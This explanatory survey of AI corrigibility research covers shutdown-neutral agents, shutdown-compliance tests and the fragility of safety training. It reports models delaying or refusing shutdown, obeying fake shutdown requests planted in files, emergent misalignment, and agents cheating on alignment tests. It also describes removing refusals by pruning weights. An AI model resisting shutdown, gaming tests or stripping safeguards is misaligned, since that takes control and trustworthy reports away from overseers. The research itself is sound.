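The theorems that make shutdown look hard assume that preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that if an agent has no preference between two options, improving either one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops that assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. An agent with this property has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

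Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent would always choose a two-day life that earns £50 over one that earns £5. It would choose at random between either of these and a one-day life that earns £5.

This seems to imply that the agent will resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world always chooses between lotteries, because every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Three conditions on consistent choice extend POST to lotteries. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them likelier, just as someone who likes every ice cream flavour on a prize wheel equally will not bribe the seller to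 bias it. Together, the conditions and this assumption imply Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

Thornley's example is an AI that cares only about paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
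| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the totals and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices at each length separately and finds that allowing shutdown is better at both, so it lets people turn it off even though its goal is badly wrong.

The proof covers every situation in which some way of allowing shutdown is better than resisting at one length at least and no worse at any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always so, because resistance uses up time and energy. But an AI might happen to build its factory on top of the shutdown button, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut it down. An AI might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If surviving after resisting led it to expect 10 paperclips instead of 2, neither choice would be better at both lengths, and Neutrality would not determine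 its choice.

Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, allows agents to make long-term investments. It adds up the value at each length and ignores how likely each length is. If paperclips count equally at every length, this condition favours resistance in the modified case by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put too little into resisting to change its chances much. This reply is a judgement about likely cases, not part of the proof.

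Building new agents is a weak point here too. Thornley argues that an AI can easily copy itself, and the copies would also be neutral, whereas making capable agents that aren't neutral would require training that people could notice. But a reply in the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a 2026 report of experiments posted on LessWrong, concedes that POST by itself gives no guarantee. A POST agent would create other agents if doing so looked good enough at every trajectory length.

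An older objection is that traders can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by leading it through a series of swaps until it pays for something it could have had free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad objects that the 2024 theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and if it cared about human wishes, it would not be indifferent to defying one. This objection works for agents that do care, but Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The two philosophers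 therefore differ mainly over how likely developers are to fail at both.

Thorstad also argues that POST makes an agent forgo too much. In his example, a game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares this to deciding not to pay your taxes because you would be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. Thornley had already answered a similar charge by arguing that the tax dodger prefers staying out of jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference for the longer life. This defends the agent's consistency, but the user still misses out on the extra coins whenever the agent doesn't press the button.

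### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a direct reason to protect the off switch. The agent has five separate objectives in a fixed order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights large enough that each objective overrides all those below it.

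Suppose each of the five objectives has a score from 0 to 1, and any real violation lowers that score by at least 0.1. Then weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 are large enough that no gain on lower-weighted objectives can make up for a violation. Disobeying loses at least 1,464.1 points, and perfect scores on the other four objectives add up to only 1,464.

Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a one-round game in which the person and the agent may each see only part of the situation. For longer tasks and agents that create other agents, another theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties, provided it has learned each objective with a small average error and plans almost optimally. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

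The large weights that protect obedience also magnify mistakes in scoring it. With the weights above, overrating a plan's obedience by 0.001 adds 14.6 points, more than the agent could gain from perfect scores on its task and side effects together. By Goodhart's law, an agent that searches hard will tend to find plans whose obedience it overrates, even if its average error is small.

Soares and colleagues had also warned that an agent protecting shutdown "at all costs" might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. If the score for the switch can rise in small steps, raising it by 0.001 adds 1.3 points here, more than the whole task is worth.

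### Training agents towards neutrality

Thornley's property is the easier one to test, because researchers can count how often an agent picks each length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a small board with a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same board many times, and for a coin of value *c* it earns

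reward = λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as now, *m* is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two rounds. In the third round, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long length and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy under this reward does both.

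In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) went beyond a single board, training neural networks on 976 boards and testing them on 200 based on new designs. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 0.75 out of 1 for how evenly they chose between lengths, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The first group also collected 74% of the coins available at the length they chose, compared with 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training boards.

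They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it a choice between influencing a human overseer and leaving the overseer's control intact. It influenced the overseer in 47% of cases, compared with 91% for a model with an ordinary reward. However, 47% is close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

The LessWrong report describes a more careful test with two larger models. The researchers trained each model on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad outcome at each of two lengths. On new kinds of tasks, Qwen3-8B's probability of choosing the longer option fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and it still avoided the bad outcomes. The researchers then tested the models on a kind of choice that was not in their training. As in the paperclip example, a model could accept a lower score at each length to make a late shutdown more likely, which raised its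 expected score.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so the training did more than make them choose at random. But under Neutrality, an agent never gives anything up to influence when it is shut down, and a model that picks its answers according to these probabilities would still do so between a fifth and a third of the time. In control tests, Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts and favoured a later shutdown when that was better at every length. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even then, which suggests that it had learned a cruder rule. All of these tests used short written choices, and the researchers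 have not yet tested agents on long tasks with real software.

### Where the brittleness goes

The later designs remove some of the brittleness and shift the rest to other assumptions. Utility indifference needs an exact balance, whereas POST needs only that the agent choose at random between trajectory lengths. The odds need not be even, so slightly inaccurate training does not undo the argument. POST does not depend on the agent having good goals, but it does depend on the trained model having the property in every situation that matters and meeting the other conditions of the proof. Language models so far have met these requirements only partly. Thornley expects POST to be easier to train reliably than good values, because a trajectory's length is easy to observe and the rule is simple, but no experiment has yet compared the two. Nayebi's design depends heavily on how accurately the agent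 has learned what counts as obedience.

The designs also assume that the agent can recognise a genuine shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and asking seven current models to continue. When the models could check a digital signature, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. In a smaller run without signatures, non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B.

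Models that obeyed shutdown requests more readily were often easier to fool with fake ones. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake requests in files and query results that the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Signing genuine requests helps models reject fakes, but safety then depends on who holds the signing key. Models also did not always obey requests with valid signatures. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it.

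## How safety training holds up in language models

Developers use examples to train language models such as Fable 5 and Kimi K3 to obey shutdown requests and refuse to help with crimes. The models contain no hand-written rule that makes them do so. Because a model can generalise to requests that weren't in its examples, developers don't have to foresee every case, which removes one source of the brittleness of written rules. But they can't easily tell what a model has learned. Several lessons may fit the same examples equally well and lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change.

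### How developers train a model to be safe

A developer first trains a network to predict text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Most safety behaviour comes from two later stages, which *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes as the modern standard. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies, including refusals. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between replies.

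The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)</sup>)

If *A* scores two points more than *B*, the formula predicts that people will prefer *A* 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the average of

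*r*(reply) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term limits how far the model can go to raise its score from the reward model, which captures only part of what people want. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons.

An AI can also make the comparisons, which is cheaper than paying people. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own replies, and an AI judges which of two replies fits them better. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Developers write the principles in ordinary language but rely on training to instil them, so a sound principle does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

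### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma mostly changed the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. These open models are now several generations old.

The finding matters because of how probabilities multiply:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

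Suppose training cuts the probability that a reply starts badly from 0.7 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it continues badly after such a start at 0.9. The model now gives a harmful reply to fewer than one in a thousand requests and does very well in tests, but a reply that starts badly will still probably continue badly.

Qi and colleagues first showed that such a shortcut is available. They gave Llama's base model, which had no safety training, 330 harmful requests, and it gave harmful replies to 69% of them. When they started each reply with a stock refusal, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. They then compared the safety-trained and base models token by token over harmful replies and found that the two differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that.

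This happens because of how models are trained. People who write example replies don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In preference training, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces a bad opening, so training almost never penalises what it would write after one.

To supply the missing examples, the researchers made 256 in which a harmful reply breaks off and becomes a refusal, then trained Llama 2 further on a mixture of these and ordinary requests. When a reply had started harmfully, the model went on to give harmful content 42% to 57% of the time before this training and 3% to 5% of the time afterwards. Two other kinds of attack still worked, but their success rates fell from 37% to 18% and from 55% to 11%. A judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8% before the training.

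*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged preference training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. The effect of shallow training has usually worn off by then. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that researchers can distinguish harmful replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reading the model's internal state there. The distinction becomes clearer as the replies get longer. The model therefore has the information it needs to stop, even when training has not taught it to use that information. Shallowness looks like a fault in the training data that developers can largely correct, rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

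People still deliberately misuse AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although nobody has systematic data on how common it is.

### How much of a network carries refusals

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched two Llama 2 chat models for the weights behind refusals, weights being the numbers that make up a network. They scored each weight's importance to refusing harmful requests and to ordinary tasks, then picked out those that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights, about 3% of the total, to zero raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to over 90%, while accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed largely the same.

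Safety training occupies only a small share of the network's weights, but a further test suggests that this is not why it is fragile. If later training undid the refusals by altering those weights, freezing them should have protected the model, but it helped only against minor modifications. Wei and colleagues suggest that later training may open new pathways around the original mechanism. The experiment does show that refusals were separable from abilities, so anyone who held the weights could remove the refusals and keep the abilities.

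In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration in a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and identified ten features out of 2.1 million that most strongly controlled harmful behaviour. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in versions that had become misaligned.

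If refusals can be stripped out, a developer can try to make sure the model has little to reveal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the data used in a model's first stage of training builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. The idea is that removing refusals only recovers knowledge the model already has, so someone who removes them would still have to supply whatever the filtering kept out.

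Filtering training data covers fewer kinds of harm than refusal training does. It suits specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which appears in a limited set of documents. It does little to prevent deceit, which a model can learn from novels and newspapers. Developers still have to list the dangerous subjects in advance, and an agent that can search the internet may find the material that was filtered out.

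### Later training with unexpected effects

Many companies train a finished model further on their own data. Qi and colleagues tested three harmless kinds of further training. After Llama 2 learned to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate was 15.4% after it learned to write database queries and 3.3% after it learned school mathematics. Gemma's rate barely changed and stayed below 3% in all three cases. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens of a reply, Llama 2's rates stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%. The model learned summaries and queries almost as well as before, but its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without the penalty.

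Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones, an effect first reported in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

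The altered models typically went on refusing openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Since the insecure code was the same whether or not the user asked for it, its content alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the intention behind the examples, because a malicious assistant would slip flaws into someone's program.

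The experiment is relevant to the proposed remedy of teaching models the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour, because it suggests that the reason attached to an example affects how a model generalises from it. However, it shows only that a harmless reason prevented a bad lesson from spreading. It did not test whether good reasons make a good lesson last through later training.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and in models rewarded for wrong answers. Earlier safety training gave no meaningful protection when the later training used examples, though it reduced the effect when the later training used rewards. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly malicious.

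The practical importance of this effect depends partly on how realistic the data are. Betley and colleagues report that in OpenAI's experiments, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that narrow data are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. A company whose data contain a few careless errors is therefore in less danger than the headline result suggests.

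The damage also seemed easy to repair. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues at first got an even better result with a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, which recovered after 40 good examples and then resisted a second round of bad ones. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make the repaired model misbehave again. Their main experiments used a single model, so they don't overturn the OpenAI result, but they show that an incidental difference in the data, such as answer length, can easily make a repair look more effective than it is.

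### Which models are susceptible

The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate *r* before training and *r*′ after it, the shift is

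Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The shift is the deterioration caused by training, as a fraction of the most that was possible. A model that deceives in 60% of test cases before training and 80% after has a shift of 0.5, because its deception rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points.

| Model | Average shift over eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
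| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights, and it has no clear relation to the shift. The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8 changed little because its unusual design meant that their training method left an important part of most layers untouched, so its result may not reflect newer safety training. Gemma 4 has a low average shift but a large shift in deception, which an overall score would hide. Ministral, at the top, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. The researchers trained each combination only once.

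From a review of earlier work, they also report that existing remedies reduce emergent misalignment without removing it, and that some only hide it. After one of these latter remedies, a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

### Whether capability brings robustness

The evidence from language models is mixed on whether more capable systems will make fewer mistakes of this kind. Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker OpenAI models, but Domingues and colleagues found no pattern by size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it covers, including the very large Qwen3.5-397B.

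Go is a cleaner test because its rules are fixed and the best programs are far stronger than any human. The programs that beat KataGo in 2022 exploited its poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo did not notice that such a group was in danger until it was too late to save it. The attacking programs were otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a Go expert who co-wrote it learned the method and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

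People can explain the danger to a novice, so the fault looked fixable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three attempts to fix it. KataGo's developers had added hand-written ring positions to its practice games. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new Go program on a different type of network, in case the old type was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each of the three resulting programs.

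| Repair | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, first new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, first new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

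The repairs worked well against the attacks they were built for. The version of KataGo trained on practice positions never lost to the original attacker, and after each round of the nine-round test, the program usually beat every earlier opponent. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo had seen many examples of the danger and still had not learned the general idea, which a novice can learn from one explanation. Attacks also took fairly little computing power. The two attackers in the nine-round test used under 5% and 26% of what had gone into the program they beat.

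Extra search helped Go programs a great deal against one attacker and much less against others. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make the programs robust, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against copies of itself and seldom meets strange strategies. Language models learn from human text, so they need not share this weakness. Even so, Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended, real-world uses than in Go.

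### Automating the search for remedies

Training a model against one fault at a time is slow when people do it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the work to AI agents for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and sharing their results.

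Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This made it hard to score well by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's abilities, and kept one further test for each failure hidden from the agents.

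The best-scoring method improved on the untrained model in all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour for each agent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

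In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan.

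On present evidence, these methods mainly make patching faster rather than making models robust, though the patches are broader than usual. The hidden tests and simulated conversations show some robustness to new situations, which is more than a patch against one exploit achieves, but this generalisation disappeared when the agents worked from a single test. The researchers trained each larger model afresh, so their success on those models shows that the training method transfers, not that a trained model stays safe when it changes. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training, nor did they train a new attacker against each repaired system, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

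Faster patching still helps a developer who plans to repair each generation of models before building the next. But patching depends on a reliable test for each failure, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In the Opus trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard for people to check, automated work may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, which could lead developers to wrongly believe the next model is safe.

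This speed may also become harder to maintain. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. They think safety may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

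## Agents that are uncertain about what people want

Patching and safety training both start from an objective or examples that people have chosen, then repair the resulting behaviour. Russell instead proposes a machine that stays uncertain about its objective. The assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, expresses this idea mathematically.

### One reward, known only to the person

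An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, who receive exactly the same reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

*R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>R</sub> are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ, and revises it as it watches what the person does.

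Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals from behaviour, but it has two faults. First, the robot could adopt its owner's goals as its own, and so try to get coffee for itself in the morning. The shared reward fixes this, because the robot's aim is always to do well for the person. Second, the method assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

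In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, but the robot would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally good and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

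The person teaches and the robot learns because doing so raises the reward they share, not because a rule requires it. The same incentive leads the robot to watch people, since their actions are evidence about θ, and to ask a question when the answer is likely to improve its choice enough to outweigh the burden of asking. It also leads the robot to defer when the person's decision contains information it lacks.

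The lesson works only if the robot interprets it as the person intended. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot can infer from one action depends on the person's whole policy. For example, making one of each means "about equal" only if people with a strong preference would have done something else. The best result in an assistance game assumes that the players have coordinated perfectly on such meanings beforehand, which real people and machines seldom do.

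### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Without waiting, the robot can expect the larger of the expected value E[*U*] and 0. A person who judges perfectly allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

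Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be good and could be bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring has an expected value of 9, because the person blocks the action if it is bad. Even though the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, it gains 2 by leaving the switch alone. Utility indifference, by contrast, gives an agent no positive reason to keep its switch.

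The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision is linked to the value of the action. If a faulty circuit switched the robot off half the time at random, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch. The design therefore gives the robot a reason to accept being switched off by a person but not by a random fault, and it gives the robot less reason to accept this from a person whose decisions are unreliable.

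If the person makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, the robot estimates that it serves the person better by ignoring the switch. Ignoring it is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch.

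Their own model of human error is kinder to deference, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random.

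A robot that is less certain than its evidence justifies produces less value, and in the paper's simulations this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. A designer who wants a useful product therefore has a reason to reduce the uncertainty that keeps the robot from disabling its off switch.

### More tasks and more people

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the person. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) change these conditions one at a time. In their first example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the action is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which it might find a better one. It disobeys the shutdown order because it does best by doing nothing in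 this round and proposing the other action in the next.

Letting the person also answer "wait" is a small change that fixes this. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that it has no better option to offer, so it has no reason to stay on.

Human error is harder to repair. People judge long plans badly, so a robot that proposes them has more reason to discount people's judgment. It could propose one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask before picking up a mug and again before rinsing a plate. If each question burdens the person, the best robot will act on some of its guesses without asking. In the example above, where deferring gains 2, it stops asking once the burden of a question exceeds 2. Freedman and Gleave call some of this behaviour "near-corrigible" and suggest that it may still protect people from the worst outcomes, but they leave that question to future research.

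When a robot serves several people who want different things, they may also have reasons to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches each person choose among options and then maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. Someone with a mild preference can gain by acting as if it were strong. People lose something when they choose a worse option to mislead the robot, and the paper explores how far this loss keeps them honest.

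### What happens when the agent stops being uncertain

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table keeps the values +10 and −20 from the example and changes only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
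| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99.9% confident it knows what a person wants will treat them as too unreliable to defer to, even if they wrongly press the off switch only once in 200 times. This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, people lose control in the cases where they need it.

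Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is still uncertain can foresee that it will learn more, and it may be able to learn without leaving a person in control of the switch. In the example, a robot that disables the switch, finds out for itself whether the action is good, and then decides can expect 9. If the person ever makes mistakes, this is more than the 9 − 11*e* the robot can expect from deferring to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result treats the person's decision about the switch as the only source of information, and that other sources may give the robot a reason to disable the switch.

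What the robot learns also depends on the rule it uses to interpret evidence, and people have to write that rule. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, gives a deliberately absurd example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. People try to switch it off, arguing that they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them what it is, they answer "red", and it no longer needs them. It was never uncertain about whether people wanted the paperclips at all, which was its mistake.

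The post also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell was answering the objection that learning human values only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to write the rule for learning them. He replied that all of computer science works this way. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write a procedure for finding square roots and prove it correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a good rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than a full list of values. But he argued that the AI would still resist being switched off unless the rule were perfect, in which case nobody would need to switch it off. On this view, the design makes it easier to give an AI correct values but no easier to correct mistakes.

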